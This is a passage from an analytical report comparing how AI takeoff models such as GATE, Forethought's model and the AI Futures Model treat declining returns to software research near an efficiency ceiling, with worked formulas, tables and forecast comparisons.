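The defaults of 4 and 5 OOMs are close to the trend-based figure, and even the top of Epoch's range, 8 OOMs, is below the other two. The trend is the weakest guide to a ceiling because it only suggests how far progress will probably continue, not where it must stop. But Epoch defines the maximum as the best that the current deep learning paradigm can achieve, which could be well below the best that any algorithm can achieve. Forethought's 6 to 16 OOMs, which start from a later date, include gains from learning algorithms better than the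 brain's. The two ceilings therefore differ, and a loop that invented a new paradigm could pass GATE's.

In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE for Epoch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found it unclear how the model handled some of the most important questions about takeoff, including "how returns on software R&D go down as you approach limits". As far as Greenblatt could see, the model's assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, which Greenblatt considered a fatal flaw. Greenblatt had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it.

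The complaint about limits is fair, although the published paper does give a formula for how growth falls (Equation 6). The paper doesn't translate that formula into returns, so readers need the derivation above to see that the default ceilings push r below 1. The complaint about superhuman performance is more fundamental, and no choice of ceiling function would resolve it. GATE's research equation has no term for AI researchers who are faster or better than people, so any such advantage can enter only through the size of the budget.

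### Bending the straight line

A modeller can also bend the straight line by raising 1 − x/D, the share of the headroom that remains, to a power k:

r = r₀ × (1 − x/D)^k

At k = 1 this is the straight-line rule. If k is below 1, r stays high for longer and falls steeply near the ceiling, and as k nears 0 the curve approaches the hard stop. If k is above 1, r falls steeply at first and then flattens out. This family is meant for testing how much the curve's shape matters and isn't derived from a theory of research.

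Setting k above 1 can represent Davidson's doubt about the straight line. In Davidson's example, r starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away. For r to drop below 1 within 4 OOMs, k would have to be about 4.5, which would make the curve far from straight.

The growth law for this family is less tidy. For any k other than 1 it is

growth rate ∝ S^p × exp[β₀h₀ × (h/h₀)^(1 − k)/(1 − k)]

where β₀ and h₀ are the initial values of β and h. The formula has an odd consequence when k is below 1. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls to zero, but the pace of progress doesn't. With k = 0.5, software reaches the ceiling at about 1/160 of its initial pace, which corresponds to a doubling time of about five years, and nothing in the equation prevents it from going on. A modeller who chooses k below 1 therefore has to add a hard stop as well.

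### What the straight line and GATE have in common

Forethought's rule is a formula for r and GATE's is a formula for growth, which hides how similar they are. Under the straight-line rule, β rises as headroom shrinks, and in the present notation it equals β₀h₀/h. A 1% gain in software therefore takes β₀h₀/h percent off the pace. A factor of h in the growth rate takes off 1/h percent, as in GATE, and a factor of h^c takes off c/h percent. So the straight line is equivalent to a factor of h raised to the power β₀h₀:

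straight line: growth rate ∝ S^p × h^(β₀h₀)

GATE: growth rate ∝ S^(p − β) × h

Both are special cases of one law:

growth rate ∝ S^(p − b) × h^c

r = p/(b + c/h)

Here b is the part of the difficulty that does not depend on the ceiling, and c measures how strongly the ceiling slows research.

| Rule | b, ordinary fishing-out | c, power of the remaining headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop, below the ceiling | 0.25 | 0 |
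| GATE's function, with β left at 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| GATE's function, with β lowered so that r starts at 1.2 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Straight line | 0 | 6.3 |

*Own calculation: p = 0.3, β₀ = 0.25, ceiling 11 OOMs away.*

The straight line has no separate fishing-out term, so all of the difficulty, including today's, comes from the approaching ceiling. GATE keeps ordinary fishing-out and adds the ceiling to it. In the version that starts at r = 1.2, the ceiling accounts for only 16% of the initial difficulty, so GATE's rule begins much closer to the hard stop than to the straight line. That share would be larger if the ceiling were closer. With a ceiling only 1.7 OOMs away, GATE's fishing-out parameter b would be zero and its rule would be identical to the straight line.

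The power c also determines how fast software improves near its ceiling. Under GATE's rule, once little headroom is left, each halving of the headroom takes about as long as the one before. Under the straight line, each halving takes about 40 times as long as the one before. This is why software 2 OOMs below its ceiling needed more than two years for its next doubling in the earlier worked example.

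The logistic factor doesn't fit this law exactly, but within the last order of magnitude before the ceiling it behaves almost like GATE's function, because 1 − S/Smax is nearly equal to h when h is small. Further from the ceiling, the logistic factor has almost no effect, while GATE's function already slows research.

| OOMs left | Hard stop | Logistic factor | GATE's function | Curve, k = 0.5 | Straight line | Curve, k = 2 |
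|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 5.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

*Own calculation of the local r: p = 0.3, with every rule starting at r = 1.2. For GATE's function this means lowering β to 0.21.*

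All six rules have the same r today and the same ceiling, but at the halfway point their values of r range from 0.30 to 1.20. The value of c has little support in either paper. *GATE* introduces its ceiling function without arguing for a power of one over, say, a power of three. The straight line's 6.3 comes from joining today's estimate of r to zero at a guessed ceiling. Any value of c between 0 and 6.3 would also give an initial r of 1.2 if b were adjusted to match.

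### The Full Takeoff Model

Before the Forethought paper, Davidson built a larger simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy presented in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that its core is three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. GATE borrows several ideas from the Full Takeoff Model, including its method for estimating the hardware ceiling.

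The model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) starts r for hardware at 5.2, meaning that computation per dollar doubles 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and lowers it towards zero as chips approach physical limits. The cost of each doubling of computation per dollar therefore rises at an increasing rate. Davidson calls the decline in r a conservative adjustment to simply extending the trend. Historical estimates of r also fell, from about 7.1 for 1970–2008 to 4.3 for 2008–2018, although the estimate for graphics processors alone is 5.2 for 2006–2022.

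For software, r starts at 1.25. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an essay on the website LessWrong, quotes Davidson as saying that even if the loop accelerates at first, software returns "become worse before we go to infinity" and the doublings start to slow. The *GATE* paper adds that Davidson based the maximum for software on the efficiency of the human brain. The Full Takeoff Model therefore caps software, and its returns fall, but Davidson explains the decline in words, with no equation alongside. These sources establish where r starts and ends, but not whether it follows a straight line, GATE's curve or something else between those points.

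The gap matters less for the Full Takeoff Model than it would for Forethought's model. Davidson designed the earlier model to estimate the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. Davidson's best guess is that this requires about 4 OOMs of effective compute, much of it from better chips and higher spending. If the software ceiling is 12 OOMs away, most of its effect on r comes after the period the model covers, unless r falls early.

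### The AI Futures Model

The most recent of these models, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), divides AI research into coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated both, the project expects taste to drive most of any further acceleration, because a fixed supply of computing power for experiments limits the gains from coding. The model still uses Jones's equation for software progress. If m is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, improvements in taste alone can accelerate the loop when m is greater than β. Here m replaces p, so r is m/β.

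With the project's median parameters, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 (own calculation). In 38% of the project's simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17%, doubling times shrink at least as fast as in the project's previous model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Shrinking at least that fast corresponds to an r of about 2 or more (own calculation).

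The model does have a limit. Its last stage ends with AI "asymptoting at the limits of intelligence", so progress levels off gradually. The post announcing the model gives no formula for this levelling off and leaves the detailed equations to the project's website. Corrections in January 2026 changed some forecasts slightly but didn't add a formula. The quoted phrase suggests a limit on how able AI can become, which may differ from the limit on how efficiently software can use a chip.

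The percentages above don't account for this limit. AI Futures Project justifies the simplification by saying that limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence. By its definition, a superintelligence must be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project also notes that GATE and the Full Takeoff Model continue past full automation of AI research, but that their creators don't claim to model that period well.

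Whether a model can safely ignore limits until superintelligence depends on the rule it uses. With a hard stop, ignoring them is safe as long as superintelligence is below the ceiling. With the logistic factor, it is nearly safe if at least 2 OOMs remain above superintelligence. Under GATE's function, a loop that starts with an r of 1.2 and 11 OOMs of headroom still has an r of 1.13 after 3 OOMs, so ignoring the limit causes a modest error. If r falls in a straight line instead, it is already 0.87 by then, and a model without limits would show progress speeding up when it was slowing down. In the project's median case the loop is slowing anyway, so a limit can only make it slow faster. Leaving out the limit matters most in the 38% of simulations where the doublings get shorter, because a falling r could end the acceleration.

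## How many orders of magnitude does each rule allow?

The comparison assumes for every rule that software is 11 OOMs below its ceiling on the day AI takes over AI research, and that p is 0.3. For each rule, r starts at either 1.2 (Forethought's median) or 2.4, and the calculation stops when r falls to 1. The figures from here on are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

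| Rule | OOMs before acceleration ends, r₀ = 1.2 | Peak pace, r₀ = 1.2 | OOMs before acceleration ends, r₀ = 2.4 | Peak pace, r₀ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, k = 2 | 1.0 | 1.06 times | 3.9 | 2.6 times |
| Straight line | 1.8 | 1.12 times | 6.4 | 5.3 times |
| GATE's function, β unadjusted | 2.3 | 1.03 times | 8.5 | 7 times |
| Curve, k = 1/2 | 3.4 | 1.2 times | 9.1 | 13 times |
| GATE's function, β lowered to fit r₀ | 6.1 | 1.6 times | 9.0 | 15 times |
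| Logistic factor | 9.7 | 2.9 times | 10.2 | 51 times |
| Hard stop | 11 | 3.5 times | 11 | 84 times |

*Own calculation: ceiling 11 OOMs away, p = 0.3. Peak pace is relative to the pace on the first day of full automation.*

With r₀ at 1.2, acceleration ends after a tenfold improvement in software under one rule and after a hundred-billionfold improvement under another. The peak pace of progress hardly differs, reaching only 3.5 times the initial pace even under the hard stop, where the loop accelerates all the way to the ceiling. With r₀ at 2.4, the points where acceleration ends are closer together, but the peak pace ranges from 2.6 to 84 times the initial pace. The choice of rule therefore mostly affects where acceleration ends when r starts only slightly above 1, and how fast progress becomes when r starts well above 1.

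With an unadjusted β, GATE's function lets the loop accelerate for half an order of magnitude longer than the straight line does. But the pace rises by only 3%, compared with 12% for the straight line, because r starts at only 1.04.

In the online discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson argued that even if r is above 1 when AI first automates AI research, there is a good chance that it falls below 1 within the next 10 OOMs. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, r falls below 1 within 10 OOMs under every rule in the table except the hard stop. It is harder to tell whether this happens after 1 OOM or after 9.

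### A fixed share or a fixed distance?

Setting r to 1 in each formula gives the headroom that remains when acceleration ends:

straight line: remaining share of the headroom = 1/r₀

curves: remaining share of the headroom = r₀^(−1/k)

GATE's function: remaining headroom = 1/(p − β), in natural-log units

logistic factor: remaining headroom = ln(1 + 1/(p − β)), in natural-log units

Acceleration ends at a fixed share of the headroom under the first two formulas, but under the last two it ends at a fixed distance from the ceiling, however far away the ceiling was at the start.

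The loop's margin, p − β, is 0.05 when r₀ is 1.2. GATE's function subtracts 1/h from it, so the margin reaches zero when h, the distance left to the ceiling, is 20 natural-log units, or 8.7 OOMs. If the headroom is 11 OOMs at the start, acceleration therefore ends after an efficiency gain of 2.3 OOMs.

The logistic factor cancels the same margin much later, when software reaches 1/21 of the best possible efficiency, or 1.3 OOMs below the ceiling. Ord suggests a slightly different damping term for an intelligence explosion, which takes the undamped growth and subtracts its square divided by a large constant. Applied to this loop, it also ends acceleration after 9.7 OOMs, so the exact form of this kind of damping seems to matter little.

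The difference between a share and a distance becomes important once we admit that nobody knows where the ceiling is. Forethought's range runs from 6 to 16 OOMs:

| Rule | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, k = 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Curve, k = 1/2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| GATE's function, β unadjusted | never accelerates | 2.3 | 7.3 |
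| GATE's function, β lowered to fit r₀ | 2.5 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| Logistic factor | 4.7 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| Hard stop | 6 | 11 | 16 |

*Own calculation: OOMs before acceleration ends, with r₀ = 1.2 and p = 0.3.*

Under the straight line with an r₀ of 1.2, moving the ceiling one OOM further away adds only a sixth of an OOM of acceleration. Under GATE's function with a fixed β, it adds a whole OOM, provided there is any acceleration at all. If the ceiling is 6 OOMs away, the loop under GATE's function begins inside the 8.7-OOM zone where r is below 1, so r starts at 0.93 and progress slows from then on. Errors in the estimated ceiling therefore matter much more under GATE's function than under the straight line.

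The ceilings in *GATE* itself are even closer. Epoch AI's range for them extends to 8 OOMs above 2025 software, so with p at 0.3 and an unadjusted r₀ of 1.2, a software-only loop would not accelerate under any ceiling in that range. With r₀ at 2.4, the zone without acceleration shrinks to 2.5 OOMs, so the default ceiling of 4 OOMs would leave room for 1.5 OOMs of acceleration.

Under both kinds of rule, p affects how strongly the loop accelerates, but only under GATE's function does it also affect how many OOMs the acceleration lasts. With that function and a p of 0.15, the bottom of Forethought's range, the loop cannot accelerate within 17.4 OOMs of the ceiling, so an r₀ of 1.2 gives no acceleration even with the most distant ceiling. At 0.6, the top of the range, that distance falls to 4.3 OOMs, and acceleration lasts for 6.7 of the 11 OOMs.

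Chan and colleagues' parameters are a more extreme case. With their λ of 1.40 used as p, and a β of 1.01, the margin is 0.39 and the zone is only 1.1 OOMs deep, so the loop would accelerate for 9.9 of the 11 OOMs. With the same r of about 1.4 but a p of 0.3, acceleration ends after 5.8 OOMs. The straight line gives 3.1 OOMs in both cases. A forecaster who accepts GATE's function therefore needs good evidence about p as well as r, and p has received much less attention.

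Units matter for the same reason. If each OOM of training efficiency is worth two OOMs of software, as Forethought guesses, then 11 OOMs of training efficiency are 22 OOMs of software. Under the straight-line rule, acceleration still ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Under GATE's rule, it ends 8.7 OOMs of software short of the ceiling. That is only 4.3 OOMs of training efficiency, so acceleration lasts for 6.7 OOMs of training efficiency instead of 2.3.

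### Does today's r already include the ceiling?

GATE's function appears twice in the tables because a measured r of 1.2 may already include the slowdown from nearing the ceiling. If it doesn't, β stays at 0.25 and acceleration lasts 2.3 OOMs. If it does, β drops to 0.21 and acceleration lasts 6.1 OOMs.

A change of 0.04 in β has such a large effect because the margin, p − β, is so small. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.21 raises the margin from 0.05 to 0.09, which cuts the distance at which acceleration ends from 8.7 OOMs to 4.9. When r₀ is 2.4, the margin is already 0.175, and the same correction changes that distance only from 8.5 to 9.0 OOMs.

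An r estimated from past progress should include the drag. But then acceleration no longer ends at a fixed distance from the ceiling, because a closer ceiling must explain more of today's difficulty and leaves less for ordinary fishing-out to explain. The share of the headroom that the loop covers before acceleration ends becomes

z/(1 + z), where z = (p − β₀) × h₀

Here β₀ is the total difficulty measured at the start and h₀ is the initial headroom. The share is 41% with 6 OOMs of headroom, 56% with 11 and 65% with 16. Under this rule, the loop accelerates at first whenever the measured r is above 1, no matter how close the ceiling is. With Epoch AI's default ceiling of 4 OOMs, acceleration would last about 1.3 OOMs.

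This comparison still isn't fair, because Forethought gets the 1.2 by taking an r of 1.7 for recent software and lowering it to account for the progress software will make before AI automates the research. How far r falls in that time depends on the rule, so the next table starts every rule at 1.7, with full automation 3 OOMs away and the ceiling 14 OOMs away, as in Forethought's variant that begins with present-day AI.

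| Rule | r when AI automates AI research | Further OOMs before acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| Curve, k = 2 | 1.05 | 0.3 |
| Straight line | 1.34 | 2.8 |
| Curve, k = 1/2 | 1.51 | 6.2 |
| GATE's function, β lowered to fit | 1.62 | 8.2 |
| Logistic factor | 1.70 | 10.0 |
| Hard stop | 1.70 | 11 |

*Own calculation: r = 1.7 with 14 OOMs of headroom, full automation 3 OOMs later, p = 0.3.*

The gap between the straight line and GATE's function grows from half an OOM in the first table to more than 5 OOMs here. Most of that gap comes from fitting both rules to the same evidence at the same date. Starting every rule at 1.2 is easier to follow, but it assumes that r falls equally far under every rule before AI automates the research.

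### Three meanings of "fizzle"

Forethought asks how much progress there will be before the intelligence explosion "fizzles out". The phrase could refer to at least three different moments:

- r falls below 1, so that each doubling of software starts to take longer than the one before.
- The pace of progress falls back to what it was on the first day of full automation.
- The pace falls back to what human researchers achieved in the years before automation.

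In the median straight-line case, full automation immediately makes software progress eight times faster. The first moment comes after 1.8 OOMs and about 2 months, the second after 3.5 OOMs and about 4 months, and the third after 7.5 OOMs and about 17 months. After the loop fizzles at 1.8 OOMs, software improves by a further 5.7 OOMs before progress is as slow as it was under human researchers.

These are the three moments for every rule:

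| Rule | r falls below 1 | Pace back to its first-day level | Pace back to that of human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, k = 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Straight line | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| GATE's function, β unadjusted | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| Curve, k = 1/2 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| GATE's function, β lowered to fit r₀ | 6.1 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Logistic factor | 9.7 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Hard stop | 11 | 11 | 11 |

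*Own calculation: OOMs of software gained by each moment, with r₀ = 1.2, p = 0.3, a ceiling 11 OOMs away and an initial eightfold speed-up.*

The rules differ by a factor of eleven on the first moment but only by about two on the third, because the eightfold jump adds a lot of speed to the loop, and the ceiling has to cancel that extra speed before progress is back to its old pace. The size of the jump doesn't affect the first two moments. For the straight line, changing it from 2-fold to 32-fold, the ends of Forethought's range, moves the third moment from 5.7 to 8.5 OOMs.

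Davidson said in the discussion of the Forethought paper that once r is below 1, "things slow down fairly quickly", and how quickly depends on the rule. The pace falls from its peak to the old human level within 1.3 OOMs under the logistic factor, but takes 5.7 OOMs to do so under the straight line. For the first 1.6 of those 5.7 OOMs, progress is still faster than on the day the loop began.

Which moment matters depends on what one wants to know. The first moment is the relevant one for judging whether the loop is still feeding on itself, and so whether to extrapolate the acceleration seen in doubling times. Progress is also fastest then, so people who oversee the research will have the least time per improvement. The local definition of self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues uses the same condition, that the growth rate is higher when technology is better. Tadepalli sets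 a stricter test for an explosion, that the growth rate must keep rising however good the technology becomes. No rule with a ceiling can pass that test, so for those rules the useful question is how long the local condition holds.

The second moment matters to planners who have prepared for the speed of the first day. Suppose a developer's safety team can just keep up when progress is eight times faster than before. In the median straight-line case, progress is too fast for that team from the first doubling until software has gained 3.5 OOMs, but by at most 12%. If r₀ is 2.4, the excess peaks at more than fivefold.

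The third moment shows how much progress arrives ahead of the old schedule. It is closest to Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances are compressed into months or less. It also matters most to institutions that adapt at a fixed speed. The benchmark is the pace people achieved in the recent past, when good ideas were easier to find. By the time software has gained 7.5 OOMs on the straight line, the same human researchers using the same chips would be more than 1,000 times slower than the AI.

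The distinction affects Chan and colleagues' claim, made in a note, that self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for an explosion in their sense. Suppose r starts at 0.8, so the loop never accelerates, but automation still brings the eightfold jump. On the straight line, software gains more than 4 OOMs in the first year, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old pace. Progress stays above that pace until software has gained 4.7 OOMs. If compressing three and a half years of software progress into one year counts as an explosion, a large enough jump can cause an explosion without any acceleration afterwards. Their claim holds if the jump counts as part of the acceleration, or if an explosion requires more compression than this.

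A speed limit could end the acceleration many OOMs before any slowdown begins. In the sequence Ord describes, growth accelerates, then stays exponential at machine speed, then slows near the ceiling. Doubling times that level off would therefore not show that the ceiling is near. In all the rules in the tables, by contrast, the pace starts to fall as soon as it stops rising.

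## How much do published forecasts change with the rule?

Forethought's forecast of how far the loop would run uses the straight-line rule in every simulation. For each run of their Monte Carlo forecast, Davidson and Houlden drew four inputs at random from chosen ranges and ran the four lines of code. They repeated this many times to see how often progress passed a given mark.

| Input | Low end | Median | High end |
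|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r₀ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution, so a ceiling 7 years away is as likely as one 15 years away. The other three inputs have log-uniform distributions, so ranges that span the same factor are equally likely. For example, an initial speed-up between 2 and 8 is as likely as one between 8 and 32.

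In 57% of the simulations, the loop produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produces at least ten. Within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%, so about two-thirds of the loops that achieve ten years of progress in a year also achieve it in four months. Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. It places its forecast between that of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett and that of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. By a rough calculation, Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median one in the *AI 2027* research.

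### What "ten years of progress" measures

These are years of overall AI progress, and software supplied only half of that progress in the past. If hardware stays constant, software must therefore improve at six times its old pace to produce three years of progress in one year, and at twenty times its old pace to produce ten. The simulations count any one-year period, not just the first.

This differs from the number of OOMs before r falls below 1, which depends on r₀ and the ceiling and is the same however long the process takes. The forecast depends on speed, and therefore on the jump that comes with full automation.

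With the median inputs, the loop passes the three-year mark because of the initial jump, and the feedback contributes very little. If a year of AI progress equals eight doublings of software, as the online tool seems to assume, acceleration ends in the fifth month, after 1.8 years' worth of progress, but the loop still delivers 4.4 years' worth by the end of the first year. A constant pace of eight times the old one would have delivered 4.0. The loop can also pass the three-year mark without accelerating at all. With r₀ at 0.8 and an initial speed-up of 32, it slows from the first day and still completes three years of progress in about seven months (own calculations).

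### Switching the rule off

In the online discussion of the paper, Finnveden changed the tool's settings to try to work out where the two headline percentages come from. One test used the hard stop, where r stays constant until software reaches the ceiling, and another had no ceiling.

| Version of the model | At least 3 years within one year | At least 10 years within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, as published | 57% | 18% |
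| Constant r up to the ceiling | 62–67% | 33% |
| No ceiling | 62–67% | about 60% |

*The 62–67% is this report's inference. Finnveden estimated that the decline of r lowers the three-year figure by 5 to 10 points, and no ceiling in the range is near enough to prevent three years of progress.*

Removing the ceiling raises the chance of ten years of progress from 18% to 60%. About 27 of those 42 percentage points come from removing the ceiling itself, and the other 15 come from removing the gradual decline in r as efficiency approaches it.

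Finnveden explains the three-year figure by starting from r = 1, where the pace never changes. Making three years of progress in one year then requires an initial speed-up above 6, which 60% of the draws have. A loop with a smaller speed-up can still reach three years if r₀ is well above 1, and one with a larger speed-up can fall short if r₀ is well below 1. 58% of the draws have r₀ above 1, so the share that reaches three years has to be near 60%. The straight line can't change that share much, because three years of progress is only 24 doublings, and with the median ceiling r falls by just 27% over those doublings (own calculations).

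Ten years of progress is 80 doublings, so r affects the pace for much longer. If r is constant and above 1, and there is no ceiling, the pace eventually exceeds every threshold, so the probability is roughly the chance that r₀ is above 1. With a ceiling, ten years of progress must also be possible, which is true in 60% of the draws. Multiplying 58% by 60% gives 35%, close to the tool's 33%.

The straight line makes both conditions stricter, because the final year's worth of progress before the ceiling is slow and the loop needs time to build up speed before r falls below 1. Finnveden guessed that this might require a ceiling at least 11 years' worth of progress away and an r₀ above 1.5. Half of the draws meet the first condition and 40% meet the second, so about 20% meet both, which is close to the published 18%. Davidson agreed with this analysis.

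The same reasoning applies to rules that nobody has tried in the tool. The next table shows how high r₀ must be if the ceiling is 11 years away and the other inputs are at their medians. The percentages are the share of Forethought's distribution for r₀ that is above that value.

| Rule | r₀ needed for 3 years within one year | r₀ needed for 10 years within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 0.90 (63%) | 1.1 (53%) |
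| GATE's function, β lowered to fit r₀ | 0.91 (63%) | 1.2 (51%) |
| Straight line | 0.99 (59%) | 2.2 (22%) |
| Curve, k = 2 | 1.1 (54%) | 7.8 (0%) |

*Own calculation: initial speed-up of 8, p = 0.3, ceiling 88 doublings away. The percentages leave out the uncertainty in the other inputs, so they are not forecasts.*

Switching between these rules changes the chance of making three years of progress in one year by nine percentage points, and the chance of making ten years of progress from about even to zero. If r falls as early as it does with k = 2, ten years of progress in one year requires a ceiling further away than the median. With the most distant ceiling in the range, at 16 years, an r₀ of about 2.3 would be enough (own calculation).

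Davidson's doubt about the straight line matters here. Davidson told Finnveden that if even an r of 4 might fall below 1 within a few OOMs, the ten-year forecast might need more margin than a ceiling 11 years away and an r₀ of 1.5 provide. In the published simulations, most draws that reach ten years have a high r₀ that stays above 1 for many OOMs. If such cases are rarer than the straight line implies, 18% is too high, but 57% would hardly change.

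### How wide should the range for the ceiling be?

The commenter who questioned the guess about the brain's learning algorithm also objected that the whole model was far more detailed than its inputs justified. They saw just as little support for the paper's guess that better training data could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient than it is for people. They worried that casual readers would assume a forecast of an explosion's size contains evidence about what limits it.

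Davidson accepted much of this. The method had been to ask various people how AI might learn more efficiently than the brain and how large each gain could be, and then to have others review the answers. Davidson said that a suitably wide range would put more probability on very large explosions, and thought that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially. But Davidson denied that the paper had no evidence about the size of an explosion:

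- r may already be below 1 when AI takes over the research, in which case the loop would be short wherever the ceiling is.
- Ten years of progress means about 10 OOMs of efficiency, more than machine learning has gained so far and comparable to the whole history of computing hardware.
- The gap between AI and human learning is partly measurable, and a much larger or smaller gap would have changed the forecast.
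- The interviews could have turned up no large gains beyond the brain, but they turned up several.

These points are better evidence for a forecast than for a ceiling. The first is about r₀. The gap to human learning covers only 2 to 6 of the 6 to 16 OOMs, and the rest depends on the interviews. The historical comparison is the most useful of the four, but Finnveden gave two replies. First, gains of this size do happen, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Second, the efficiency records for machine learning measure how much less computation is needed to reach an old level of performance, whereas the loop needs better performance from the same computation, and there may be more room for that kind of improvement. Davidson hadn't appreciated this difference and agreed that it weakened the case against a distant ceiling.

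Finnveden also found an arithmetic error in the paper, which had added up its highest guesses for gains beyond the brain to 12 OOMs instead of 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the final figure at 10 OOMs, so the deduction for possible double counting grew from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument for it.

Davidson reran the tool with an upper limit of 16 OOMs beyond the brain instead of 10, which presumably put the ceiling 6 to 22 years beyond full automation. The chance of three years of progress barely changed. The chance of ten years rose by about 10 points from around 15%, and the chance of fifteen years of progress within four months rose from about 0% to about 10%. Davidson thought 16 OOMs was too high but a reasonable view.

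The upper tail grows so much because the ceiling truncates it. With the original range, only 10% of the draws leave room for fifteen years of progress, and nearly all of that room is in the slow stretch just before the ceiling. The wider range raises that share to 44%. The share with room for ten years rises less, from 60% to 75%, and every draw in either range has room for three years (own calculations).

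A more distant ceiling also makes the choice of rule matter less for any fixed amount of progress. On the straight line, r falls by the same total amount however far away the ceiling is, so it falls less over the first ten years' worth of progress when the ceiling is more distant. With a ceiling 30 years of progress away, making ten years of progress in one year would require an r₀ of only about 1.3, compared with 2.2 when the ceiling is 11 years away (own calculation). The shape of the decline would then matter mainly for larger explosions. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 OOMs of efficiency gains or a new paradigm that advances AI without much more effective compute.

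### Starting from present-day AI

The paper includes two variants of the model, and both keep the straight line.

| Version | 3 years within one year | 10 years within one year | 3 years within 4 months | 10 years within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Retraining from scratch | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual boost | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The ten-year figures for large explosions are slightly higher with retraining, even though developers have to use some of their software gains to speed up training runs. The difference could be chance, because the paper's figures for the main model vary by a point from one table to another. It could also be a real effect of the retraining formula, which softens both the acceleration before the crossing point and the slowdown after it. A softer slowdown could make large explosions more likely on the straight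 line, where they have to cover many doublings after acceleration has ended.

The gradual-boost variant starts with present-day AI, which speeds up software progress by 10%. The boost then grows over five years to its full value, drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. Because the simulation begins earlier, Forethought uses a higher r₀ (0.57 to 5.1, with a median of 1.7) and a more distant ceiling (9 to 19 years away).

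The new ranges are enough to explain the higher figure. The share of draws with r₀ above 1 rises from 58% to 74%, and the share with room for ten years of progress rises from 60% to 90%. The chance of meeting both conditions roughly doubles, from 35% to 67% (own calculation), and so does the forecast. The gradual start itself lowers the forecast, because weaker AI systems make the easier discoveries before full automation arrives. Davidson said that with unchanged inputs this variant would produce a slower takeoff than the main model.

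Neither 18% nor 32% is clearly the better figure. The 18% comes from a model that skips the years before full automation and corrects for them by hand. The model behind the 32% includes those years, but its r₀ of 1.7 and its ceiling come from the same uncertain estimates.

### Forecasts from 2026

Most of the more recent forecasts leave out the ceiling. Tadepalli's October 2026 forecast of a 49% chance of an explosion assumes that each improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by the same proportion, however advanced the technology already is. The 49% is therefore the chance that the loop accelerates, with no limit on how far. The forecast corresponds to Finnveden's test without a ceiling, which gave about 60%.

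Tadepalli finds that the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs is how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

The rule would matter at least as much for a large explosion, however. Ten years of progress with a ceiling 11 years away requires an r₀ of 1.1 under a hard stop and 2.2 under a straight line. A log-normal curve fitted to Tadepalli's interval for efficiency returns, 0.45 to 2.52, puts a little under half of the probability above 1.1 but only about 5% above 2.2 (own calculation, with the other inputs at Forethought's medians).

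Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, estimate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold if r stays at its present level and no other bottleneck appears. AI would then advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year. In their worked example, the tenfold rise takes about 8.5 doublings of software, or 2.6 OOMs. If r instead falls in a straight line, the pace in that example would peak at 4.6 times its initial level, even with a ceiling 11 OOMs away. The ceiling would have to be almost 17 OOMs away for the pace to reach ten times its initial level. Under GATE's function, with β lowered to fit, the pace easily passes that level even with the nearer ceiling (own calculations).

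Other updates concern the date at which AI takes over the research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in its forecasts mainly to faster progress in agentic coding. Its two lead forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4 months for one and 4.5 months for the other. The reasons it lists don't include a new view of r or of the ceiling.

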